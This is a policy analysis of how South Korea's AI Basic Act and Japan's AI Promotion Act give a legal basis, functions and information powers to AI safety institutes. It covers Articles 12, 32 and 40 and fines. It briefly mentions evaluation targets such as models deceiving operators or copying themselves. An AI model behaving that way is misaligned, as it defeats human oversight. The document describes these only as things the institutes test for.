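# The legal basis of AI safety institutes in South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

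## What is an AI safety institute, and what can a law give it?

An AI safety institute is a government body of technical experts that tests advanced AI models, develops better ways to test them, advises the rest of government and works with similar bodies abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan opened one in February 2024, and South Korea committed to creating one that May.

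Since then South Korea and Japan have each passed a general law on AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act has an article on the Korean AI safety institute (AISI). Japan's AI Promotion Act does not mention the Japanese institute, J-AISI. Yet both institutes take part in the same international work, so it is not obvious what an institute gains from being written into law.

### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three are technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. It sorts their work into research, standards and cooperation, all of which involve evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The British government listed its institute's early targets for evaluation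 in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Testers would examine whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, what harm it might do to users and society, and how well its safeguards hold against a determined attacker. They would also look for abilities that could put a model beyond human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

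Institutes put much of their effort into testing methods. Testers can underestimate a model if they do not know how to draw out its full abilities, and two teams can get different scores on the same benchmark if they run the model with different settings. Institutes therefore publish tools and guidance as well as results. The British institute, for instance, released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The mix of work varies by country. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that only the British institute had published substantial evaluations, while J-AISI had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use its partners' work.

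The model for AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. That November, at the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the European Union and ten countries, including South Korea and Japan, endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which commends the creation of such institutes and sets out a plan for an international network. South Korea's government also formalized its commitment to an institute of its own at that summit, according to *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024) ("AI safety institutes abroad: progress and implications"), a report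 by SPRi, the country's state institute for software policy.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, again including South Korea and Japan. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs, as the British institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

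The Seoul summit left each government to choose the legal form of its own institute. The Seoul Statement refers to "public and/or government-backed institutions", and the summit's main declaration, in the text the UK government published, covers research programmes and supervisory bodies as well as safety institutes. Neither wording calls for legislation.

### How an institute differs from a regulator

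A regulator can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. According to its founding paper, Britain's new AI safety institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Even its access to models depended on companies' goodwill. Leading AI companies had promised the earlier taskforce priority access, and the UK government promised only to seek the same access for the institute.

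Araujo and colleagues see the lack of regulatory powers as partly an advantage, because it keeps an institute small, quick and out of political fights. They also suggest that companies open their models to a government tester partly because they expect tougher enforcement if they don't. This conjecture about motives is hard to check, but if it is right, voluntary access depends partly on the legislature's power to act, even in a country that has passed no law on the subject.

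A single institution can do both testing and regulation. The European Union's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models and enforces rules on the companies that make them. Separating the two roles is a choice about institutional design, and what the law provides reflects that choice.

### Legal basis, functions and information power

Governments can do a lot without legislation. South Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation, which issues the criteria for drafting the country's laws, says in the chapter *입법의 필요성 판단과 입법 형식의 선택* ("Judging the need for legislation and choosing its form") that a policy needs no statute if guidance, money or other administrative measures will carry it out. For example, a minister with a budget can hire researchers to test any AI model whose developer agrees.

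South Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Regulations forbids agencies to restrict people's rights or impose duties on them through regulation that has no basis in an act. The Ministry of Government Legislation quotes this rule in its guide, *행정규칙 일반론* ("Administrative rules in general").

Three questions follow for any institute, whatever its country:

1. Does an act of the legislature create, name or authorise the body? If so, the body has a legal basis.
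2. Does the act list the body's tasks? Those are its functions.
3. Does the act let the body require documents, answers or access from someone, with a consequence for refusal? That is an information power.

An institute with a legal basis in an act is harder to abolish than one that rests on a minister's decision, because an act stays in force until the legislature amends or repeals it. A list of functions tells officials and companies what the institute is for and gives critics a standard for judging its work. Of these provisions, only a power to require information can oblige an unwilling company to provide it.

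A law can give an institute a legal basis and functions without giving it the power to obtain information. In an invented example, a parliament passes an AI Testing Act with two sections. Section 1 requires the minister to establish an AI Testing Office. Section 2 gives the office the tasks of testing advanced models, developing testing methods and advising the minister. The office asks a company for early access to its next model, and the company declines. The company has broken no law, because neither section places a duty on it. The office can only ask again, or wait for the release and test the model as any customer could.

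Now suppose parliament adds a section 3, under which a developer must answer the minister's written requests for documents within thirty days or pay a fine. The act now gives the minister an information power, but the engineers see the documents only if the minister asks for them and passes them on.

### Framework acts and the rules beneath them

South Korea enacted the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The English translation is *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Article 1, the act's purpose is to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness by setting essential rules for the sound development of AI and for trust in it.

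Japan's AI Promotion Act dates from 4 June 2025, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on a national AI plan and a ministerial headquarters took effect within three months. The Act's full title in the government's English translation is the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Its purpose under Article 1 is to promote AI research, development and use comprehensively and systematically, to improve citizens' lives and develop the national economy.

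"Framework act" and "basic act" both translate the Korean word *gibonbeop*, whose Japanese equivalent is *kihonhō*. According to the chapter *총칙 규정* ("General provisions") of South Korea's drafting criteria, a basic act sets out the principles, plans and state responsibilities for a whole field, and separate acts supply the detail. The Framework Act on Education, for example, stands above separate acts on schools and on universities. Park (2006), in *기본법의 입법모델연구* ("A study of legislative models for basic acts"), counted 43 South Korean basic acts and found that they consisted mostly of policy statements, with hardly any provisions bearing directly on citizens' rights and duties. The AI Basic Act goes further, for example by requiring foreign AI companies operating in South Korea to designate a representative in the country.

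Japanese practice is similar. According to *「基本法」とは* ("What is a 'basic act'?"), a handout from the land and transport ministry (MLIT), a basic act has the same formal rank as any other act of parliament, often sets up a body to promote the policy, and rarely affects rights and duties directly. The handout also gives the usual layout: purpose, principles and responsibilities, then basic measures, then a plan.

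The AI Promotion Act does not have "basic act" in its title, but its chapters follow the layout of one almost exactly. Its last chapter sets up a promoting body, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the Prime Minister and the other ministers. Miyazaki (2017), in *「基本法類」の構造分析* ("A structural analysis of basic-act-type laws"), discusses "basic acts" and "promotion acts" side by side. Whether the AI Promotion Act or the AI Basic Act grants strong powers depends on its articles, since being an act does not guarantee such powers and being called a "basic act" does not rule them out.

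Much of the working detail of both laws sits in instruments of lower rank.

| Country | Instrument | Who makes it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Act | National Assembly | Impose duties and penalties |
| South Korea | Enforcement decree | President | Fill in details that the act leaves open |
| South Korea | Ministerial notice | Minister | Bind outsiders only on matters that a higher rule delegates to it |
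| Japan | Act | Diet (parliament) | Impose duties and penalties |
| Japan | Cabinet order | Cabinet | Under the AI Promotion Act, regulate the headquarters and fix starting dates |
| Japan | Cabinet-approved plan | Headquarters drafts, Cabinet decides | Set out the government's own measures |
| Japan | Guideline | National government | Describe appropriate conduct, with no penalty in the act |

In South Korea, a lower rule may not contradict a higher one, according to the drafting criteria in *법령 입안의 의의* ("The meaning of drafting legislation"). The president may issue a decree on matters that an act delegates within a specific scope, or on what is needed to carry out the act. Such a decree can matter a great deal to companies. For example, the AI Basic Act's definition of "high-impact AI" lists areas such as medical devices and loan assessments, and lets a presidential decree add others.

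A ministerial notice (*gosi*) ranks lower still and ordinarily binds only officials. But South Korean courts have accepted since at least 1989 that a notice also binds the public when an act or decree delegates a specific matter to an agency and the notice stays within that delegation. Such a notice cannot make the higher rule stricter, according to the Ministry of Government Legislation.

The Japanese instruments leave less room to add duties later. Article 28 of the AI Promotion Act allows cabinet orders on matters concerning the headquarters, which would not include requiring companies to hand over documents. Article 18 provides for the plan, which the Prime Minister must publish once the Cabinet has approved it, and Article 13 provides for guidelines in line with international norms. A plan or guideline can give J-AISI work to do, but no power over anyone outside government.

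### "Shall", "may" and duties to endeavour

The verb in a provision matters as much as the rank of the instrument. "Shall" or "must" imposes a duty, while "may" gives permission. If section 1 of the invented act had said "the minister may establish an AI Testing Office", a minister who never opened one would not have breached the act. "May" can still give an official strong powers if the official may demand something and the recipient must then comply. The verb in Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which covers the Korean AISI, needs the same careful reading.

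A duty to endeavour is weaker than a plain "shall" because it requires effort but no particular result. South Korea's Framework Act on the Korean Language uses both in one article. The state shall endeavour to improve citizens' command of the language and to preserve regional speech, but it shall establish and carry out policies for people whose disabilities make language hard to use. Someone could check whether those policies exist, but it would be much harder to show that the state had not tried to preserve a dialect.

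The duties and powers in Japan's AI Promotion Act vary in strength. Under Article 8, citizens are to endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI, and under Article 25 the headquarters may request materials from public bodies. Under the firmer Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures, but the act contains no penalty for those that do not. Japanese lawyers call a duty of this kind a *kunji kitei*, a hortatory provision. Kitamura (2023), in *訓示規定の法構造* ("The legal structure of hortatory provisions"), treats such duties as a sign of how seriously lawmakers want a result. His range runs from duties where officials can correct a breach and prosecutors can pursue it, through duties where officials may advise the offender or publish the breach but cannot punish it, to duties the law provides no means to secure. By that measure, "must cooperate"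 in Article 7 is a duty in form, but it is not a power to require information.

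## What does South Korea's AI Basic Act say about its AI Safety Institute?

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act allows South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT to operate an AI safety institute. It also sets out the institute's purpose and tasks, and lets the government pay for them. This gives the Korean AISI a legal basis, but a weak one, because Article 12 does not oblige the minister to keep the institute open.

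### Purpose, tasks and funding

The article's first paragraph allows the minister to run the institute so that specialists carry out AI safety work efficiently. According to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary published in Vietnam, AI safety in the act means protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI while maintaining the basis for trust in an AI society. This is broad enough to cover both a faulty diagnostic tool and a model that helps criminals break into computers.

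The institute's tasks include:

- defining and analysing risks to AI safety
- research on AI safety policy
- research on standards and methods for assessing AI safety
- research on safety technology and standardization
- international exchange and cooperation
- support for the safe operation of AI systems.

These tasks consist of research, cooperation and support. None of them allows the institute to inspect a company, approve a model or stop a release. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026) that the institute assesses risks and supplies evidence, and that companies and the government then decide whether to release a model or restrict its features (*김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, "AI safety institute director Kim Myung-joo: 'AI risks are only beginning, and even people who don't use it will become victims'"). Article 40 gives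 the minister, not the institute, the power to demand data from AI companies, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems.

The list includes research on how to assess AI safety but doesn't mention testing particular models, which the institute also does. In the same interview, its director cited safety evaluations for the government's project to build South Korean foundation models, and assessments for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before each put AI to use. The task of supporting safe operation looks broad enough to cover such work, at least when the developer or user wants it.

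The institute's page *Organization* lists one section for policy and international cooperation, another for classifying risks and running evaluations, and a third for basic research. The policy section's duties include responding to AI risks in national security. The AI Basic Act does not apply to AI used solely for defence or national security, but that exception does not seem to cover a civilian model that an attacker misuses.

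Some newer projects fit the Act's list of tasks less closely. The institute plans to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where the public can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. In November 2026, the institute and the ministry recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangerous cases, which the institute checks and passes on to the companies concerned. Both projects could count as risk analysis. The listed tasks are general enough for the institute to take on new kinds of work without an amendment, but this also makes it hard to use them to judge what the institute has neglected.

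On money, Article 12 uses "may" again. The government may fund the institute's operation and projects, but the article guarantees no amount.

### Could a minister close the institute?

Several summaries overstate Article 12. CSET's introduction to its translation says that the law "establishes" an AI safety research institute, and the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the act as establishing one. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* is closer to the text and refers to "legal grounds for establishing" an institute.

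Because Article 12 says only "may", a future minister who no longer wanted the institute could end its projects, reassign its staff and request no further budget without breaching the article. Closing the institute would still be politically awkward, since the act would name a body that no longer existed. The article would also stay in force, so a later minister could reopen the institute without new legislation.

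Article 12 also does not give the institute legal personality, the status that lets an organisation own property, employ people and make contracts in its own name. The institute's host, ETRI (the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute), is in a stronger legal position because it comes under a general act on government-funded research institutes in science and technology. That act's article headings, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2023) publishes in English, cover corporate status, articles of incorporation, autonomous management, and the appointment and dismissal of institute presidents.

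The AI Basic Act has no provisions on the safety institute's director or independence. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's 2026 list of the Act's headings, only Article 12 names the institute, and no heading covers either subject. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the country's President chairs, has four articles, including one on when members must step aside from a decision. The safety institute may benefit from the autonomy of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), but only as part of ETRI.

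The institute's independence matters because it examines the AI industry's products, and the minister who controls it under the act also draws up the national plan for promoting that industry. When the institute evaluates models from the government's own development project, a bad result could embarrass the ministry. There is no evidence that the ministry has interfered with an evaluation, but no clause in Article 12 forbids it from doing so.

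### An institute older than its law

The institute predates the act. When the government committed to creating it in May 2024, Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, named ETRI as the host, as Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reported. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, with Kim Myung-joo as its first director.

On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed an agreement to work with the AI Safety Institute on policy research, evaluation and development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. At the opening, Kim promised to help South Korean AI companies reduce risks that could hold them back abroad. Its early staff were eight people on secondment from ETRI, according to the newspaper's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active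 International Cooperation"*, which attributed some of the institute's limitations, including a staff shortage, to its status as an ETRI affiliate.

The AI Safety Institute opened about a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it operated for almost fourteen months before the act took effect.

Article 12 names the existing institute in law, states its purpose, lists its tasks and expressly allows the state to fund it. These provisions make it easier for officials to justify the institute's work and its place in the budget, but they did not change what kind of organisation it is.

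The article's political origins are harder to trace because the act combined 19 bills. The law firm Shin & Kim counted five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* ("AI Basic Act passes the National Assembly", 2024). According to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the combined bill passed with overwhelming support from both sides despite the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law.

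On the day of the vote on the bill, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the safety institute and the national AI committee together as parts of the system for promoting AI policy. It listed the rules for high-impact and generative AI separately, as measures to build trust. The act is divided in the same way. Article 12, on the institute, is in the chapter on how the government organises its AI policy, while the duties of AI companies come two chapters later. This suggests that lawmakers saw the institute mainly as a source of expertise for the government, not as an enforcer of the new duties.

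### What the enforcement decree adds

An enforcement decree could have strengthened the institute's position, for example by setting rules for how the ministry must run it. The ministry published a draft for comment on 12 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the President signed the final version, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, and the decree and the act took effect the next day.

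The main text of the ministry's press release on the draft, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to the "designation and operation" of several support bodies, including the safety institute and the AI Policy Center. But the attached summary refers to the *designation* of institutions that support AI policy and the *operation* of the safety institute.

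The second version fits the act better. Designating a body means choosing an organisation and giving it an official role. Article 12 instead allows the minister to operate the safety institute, so the institute may not need a designation. The ministry designated the AI Policy Center in April 2026, but it is unclear whether it issued a similar decision for the safety institute.

The decree's transitional provisions treat the National AI Strategy Committee, which already existed under earlier regulations, as the committee that the act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary. The summary mentions no such provision for the safety institute. In practice, nobody seems to doubt that the institute at ETRI is the one in Article 12. It kept its name, host and director when the act took effect, and in June 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI at ETRI's Seoul office, as Park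 Jong-jin (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* ("OpenAI steps up cooperation with South Korea on safety after security, signs agreement with AI safety institute").

Even a detailed decree would protect the institute less than an act could, because the President can amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly. A government that wanted to close the institute could first remove any obstacle in the decree.

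### The AI Policy Center and the "AI institute" of 2026

The AI Basic Act provides for several bodies with similar names, and press reports do not always keep them apart.

| Article | Body | Korean name | What the article concerns | In the act since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | AI Policy Center | 인공지능정책센터 | Designation of a centre to support AI policy | Original act, 2025 |
| 12 | AI Safety Institute | 인공지능안전연구소 | Operation of an institute for AI safety | Original act, 2025 |
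| 22-2 | AI research institutes | 인공지능연구소 | Establishment and support | Amendment, January 2026 |
| 22-3 | Research institutions for securing AI technology | 인공지능기술 확보를 위한 연구기관 | Establishment and operation | Amendment, January 2026 |

Article 11 resembles Article 12 in form. It says the minister may designate a policy centre and lists the centre's tasks, which include expert advice on the national AI plan, studies of how AI affects the economy and daily life, and research on trends and legislation. According to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, the centre also carries out projects that heads of government agencies assign to it.

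The AI Policy Center opened on 30 June 2026 at the Seoul office of the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body for digital policy. The agency's AI policy office runs it, with 59 people in five teams, as Kang (2026) reported in *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다* ("AI Policy Center launches to support AI policy and technology"). Like the safety institute, it depends on an existing organisation for its staff and offices. Both bodies do policy research, but only the safety institute is tasked with developing ways to assess AI safety.

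Article 12, the safety institute's legal basis, was already in the original act, as the Korea Legislation Research Institute's 2025 list of headings shows. The amendment of January 2026, which the National Assembly passed on 30 December 2025, could easily cause confusion on this point because Digital Today reported that it created a basis for "establishing an AI institute".

The reports almost certainly refer to the new Articles 22-2 and 22-3. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) uses a clearer name, "national AI research institute", and explains that the amendment put into law a plan the government had already announced. The new articles are in the chapter on developing AI technology and promoting the industry. In Korean, the name in Article 22-2 differs from the safety institute's name by only the word *anjeon* (안전, "safety").

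The rest of the amendment also has little to do with the safety institute. It merged nine bills and, among other things, requires public bodies to give AI products priority consideration when buying goods and services, provides for a fund for AI start-ups, and helps people who have difficulty using AI. Part of it took effect with the act. The government scheduled the provisions that needed more detailed rules to take effect on 21 July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) ("Notice of draft amendments to the AI Basic Act's enforcement decree to strengthen the AI industry").

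Legislators introduced nine more bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Ahn (2026) surveyed them in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("From managing high-risk AI to looser labelling rules: about ten bills to amend the AI Basic Act"). One bill would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. None of the bills Ahn describes would require the minister to keep the safety institute open or make the institute independent of the ministry.

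## Can South Korea's institute require information from AI developers?

South Korea's institute cannot require information from AI developers. The AI Basic Act gives that power to the Minister of Science and ICT, so the institute can see only what companies choose to show it and what the minister decides to pass on. The minister's power is also limited. The act ties it to specific duties and sets low maximum fines, and the ministry has suspended most enforcement until at least January 2027.

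### What developers of the largest systems owe the minister

Article 32 sets safety duties for AI systems trained with a very large amount of computation (literal translation in Sangchul Park, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, 2026). A company covered by the article must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must submit the results to the minister, who must publish a notice on how companies should carry out these duties and submit the results.

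Article 32 requires the company to report on its safety work. It does not require the company to hand over the model, let anyone test it or wait for approval before release. It therefore gives nobody a right to pre-deployment access, meaning the chance to test a model before its public release.

The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. Researchers often estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, just over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 0.9 × 10^26, and the duties would not apply.

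The decree also requires that the system use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Article 32 applies only to a system that meets all three tests, as Digital Today also reported. The first test is numerical, but the other two require judgement, so a developer could admit that its model is above the threshold and still argue that it poses no such risk.

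According to Sangchul Park, no South Korean model had reached the threshold in early 2026. He expected it to cover a few American models, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 FLOPs for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though he called such forecasts speculative. Other models have probably reached the threshold since. But at least at first, the duty to report applied mainly to foreign companies and not to the South Korean developers closest to the institute.

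The ministry issued guidelines on Article 32 on the day the act took effect. They explain which companies and systems the article covers, how to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, and how to keep monitoring a system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. The ministry had assigned the drafting to the safety institute, and guidelines on other parts of the act to other public bodies. So the institute helped shape the reports that developers send to the minister, although Article 32 gives it no right to read them.

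Unlike the guidelines, the notice under Article 32 would bind companies, but it was still a draft in August 2026. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sent the ministry comments on the draft that month. According to the BSA, all computation related to training would count towards the threshold, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), but a company could leave out computation that did not materially improve the model's performance.

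The draft would also cover a company that brings someone else's AI within Article 32 by substantially modifying it. If one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOPs and another trains it further with 0.2 × 10^26, the second company would have all the duties, including assessing risks from the first company's training, and the first would have none.

Under the draft, companies would also have to report safety accidents to the ministry in three stages. They would report each accident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe their initial response within seven days of that first report, and within fifteen days explain the cause, the harm, what they had done about any remaining risk and how they would prevent a repeat. The government could learn more from these reports than from a developer's account of its own precautions, because the reports would cover actual failures.

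### When the minister can demand documents

Article 40 allows the minister to investigate after discovering or suspecting a breach of certain duties, or after receiving a report or complaint of one, according to Sun Gyoo Kang's *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses* (2025). These duties concern transparency (such as telling users that a product relies on generative AI), the safety of the largest systems, and high-impact AI.

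The minister may then order the company to submit relevant data, or send ministry officials to investigate. Officials may enter its offices and examine books, documents and other objects. If the investigation shows that the company has broken the act, the minister may order it to stop or correct the breach.

Article 40 applies to many more companies than Article 32 does. The maker of an AI medical device may be far below the compute threshold, but Article 34 requires providers of high-impact AI to keep documents that show their safety measures, and the minister could demand those documents if they suspected a breach. However, the minister could not use Article 40 without a suspected or reported breach. Much of the information an AI safety institute wants is for research, such as government scientists studying how a new model deceives its users, and that alone would not be grounds for a demand.

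Article 43 deals with fines, which may not exceed 30 million won, or about US$20,000. Sun Gyoo Kang lists three failures that can lead to one:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact or generative AI
- failing to name a domestic representative, for foreign companies that need one
- disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach.

The list does not include neglecting the safety duties in Article 32 or refusing to provide data during an investigation. The minister can fine a company for either only after finding a breach and issuing an order that the company then disobeys.

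| Information | Provision | Who may require it | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of safety work on the largest systems | Article 32 | Minister | No immediate fine, but the minister can investigate and order the company to comply |
| Data about a suspected or reported breach | Article 40 | Minister | No immediate fine, but an order may follow if the minister finds a breach |
| Documents and objects at the company's offices | Article 40 | Minister, through ministry officials | As in the row above |
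| Access to a model for general research | None | Nobody | No consequence |

The minister can therefore require information, since a refusal can eventually lead to a fine. But the fine comes only after several steps, each taken by the minister.

### Could the minister share these powers with the institute?

Article 39 of the act, headed "Delegation of authority and entrustment of tasks" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, covers passing the minister's work to others. In South Korean administrative law, a minister *delegates* authority to a subordinate office or a local government, and *entrusts* a task to a body outside the government hierarchy, which carries it out in the minister's place. The safety institute belongs to ETRI, which is outside that hierarchy, so the minister would have to use entrustment.

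The Government Organization Act, South Korea's general law on ministries, lets agencies entrust work such as surveys, inspections and management to outside bodies if the work does not directly concern people's rights and duties. Receiving developers' reports under Article 32 and checking their technical quality seem to fit that description. An order to hand over data, however, places a duty on the company, so it would need much clearer support in the AI Basic Act itself.

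To entrust a task, the law or decree must also identify the task and the body that will take it on. The institute's general list of tasks in Article 12 does not do this. Sangchul Park describes the decree and guidelines without mentioning any transfer of work to the institute under Article 32 or Article 40. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, likewise says that the minister has the powers to inspect companies and issue orders.

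If the decree entrusted the institute with receiving the Article 32 reports, companies would send them directly to the institute, which would no longer depend on the minister to pass them on. But the institute still could not force a company to send a report. Its researchers also could not search a company's offices, because Article 40 gives that job to the minister's officials. The researchers could help those officials interpret their findings.

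Article 41 does not solve this problem. It treats certain people who are not officials as if they were, but only, according to its heading, for "purposes of applying penalty provisions". South Korean acts often contain such a clause, usually so that prosecutors can charge the staff of an outside body with bribery offences that otherwise apply only to officials. If the clause covered a researcher at the institute who took money to approve a weak safety report, a prosecutor could charge her as an official. The clause would not give her an official's power to demand the report.

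In practice, the institute can see a developer's unpublished information either with the developer's consent or through the minister, who may have obtained it under Article 32 or Article 40. The institute's assessment for Kakao and its cooperation agreement with OpenAI both rest on consent, so what it sees through them depends on what each company agrees to share.

Article 32 neither requires nor forbids the minister to share developers' reports with the institute. Sharing them would make sense, because the institute has specialists in the subject and the minister operates it under Article 12. A company might object that it had given its trade secrets to a regulator, not to researchers who also work with its competitors. If the minister withheld a report, the institute would have no right to demand it.

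The National Assembly could change this by adding a sentence to Article 32 requiring the minister to send the reports to the institute, or one to Article 40 allowing institute staff to accompany inspectors.

### An example: a developer refuses to share its risk assessment

A hypothetical company in Seoul has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs and plans to release it in a month. The institute wants to read the company's risk assessment before the release. With the act in full operation, events might go as follows.

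1. The institute asks the company for the assessment. The company declines. It has broken no law, because the act gives it no duty to answer the institute.
2. The institute takes the matter to the ministry, which considers whether Article 32 applies. The company accepts that it has passed the compute threshold but argues that its model, a programming assistant, poses no broad risk to life or rights. The ministry disagrees, since the model could also help someone attack a power station's computers.
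3. The ministry asks for the results that Article 32 requires. The company sends a four-page summary. The ministry shares it with the institute, whose specialists notice that it leaves out any tests of the model's hacking ability.
4. The minister now suspects a breach of Article 32 and orders the company to submit the full assessment under Article 40. The company refuses. The minister cannot yet fine it, but can send officials to its offices to look for the document.
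5. The minister concludes that the company has not met its safety duties and orders it to put this right, for example by carrying out the missing tests and submitting the results.
6. The company ignores the order. The minister can now fine it up to 30 million won.

If the company complies at any point, it submits the assessment to the minister, who can share it with the institute. The institute still has no right to test the model. The company may well release the model on schedule, because nothing in Article 32 requires it to delay the release for the ministry's questions.

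A company that can afford to train such a model can easily afford the fine. It might worry more about the publicity or an order to suspend its service. Sangchul Park counts suspension orders among the minister's powers, but it is uncertain whether the minister could suspend a whole service because of an incomplete safety report. Such an order would be easier to defend the more closely the missing information was linked to a serious danger.

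During the grace period, the same dispute would probably end at step 3. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree in November 2025, it promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to help companies meet their obligations in the meantime. It also decided to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. An incomplete risk assessment for an unreleased model would be very unlikely to qualify. Without an investigation, the ministry would not issue a corrective order that the company could disobey.

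The duties still apply during the grace period. The company has had to comply with Article 32 since 22 January 2026, and the ministry can still ask for its results. The ministry promised a grace period of "at least" a year, so it can end no earlier than 22 January 2027 and could run longer.

### Are the duties too weak or too burdensome?

Civil society groups have criticised the act as too weak. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, complained that it bans no uses of AI, whereas the European Union forbids some that threaten human rights, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which published his comments, also reported objections to the delay in fines. South Korea's National Human Rights Commission had warned in September 2025 against postponing the act's regulatory provisions.

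The delay in fines and investigations greatly affects what the government can find out, though the absence of bans has little effect. The size of the fines also matters, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that they are lower than those in the EU's AI Act.

The ministry describes its approach as the minimum necessary regulation, with few obligations and sanctions for companies and broad support for the industry. That explains the low fines, but not why Article 43 leaves out the safety duties. Under that article, a company can be fined directly for failing to tell users that a chatbot uses AI, but not for failing to assess whether the model behind it could cause a disaster.

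Sangchul Park raises a different objection to the compute threshold. He argues that it needs rethinking because a model's abilities now depend heavily on the computation it uses when answering, as well as on its training. A model below the threshold might become dangerous if it had enough time to reason about each problem. His point is strong, but computation during use is harder to write into a rule because it varies by customer and task. A developer can at least work out training computation before release.

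Industry groups make the opposite complaint. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects to the act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It wants the National Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system so that the act covers only systems that create new governance problems. South Korean start-ups have also complained about the burden, and a Startup Alliance survey cited by Sangchul Park found that many were not ready for the act.

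The BSA argues that the draft notice's 24-hour deadline for a first accident report is too short, and that a company may not have found the cause of an accident within fifteen days. It points out that California generally allows fifteen days to report a critical incident and requires a report within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also finds the draft's definition of an accident too vague. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights, which in South Korea's constitution range from privacy to property, so companies might report every minor error to be safe.

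The objection to the 24-hour deadline is the weaker of the two, because the company only has to tell the ministry that something has happened and can explain it later. The fifteen-day deadline for a full explanation is harder to justify, since a rushed investigation could identify the wrong cause. A simple solution would be to let companies file a provisional explanation and correct it later.

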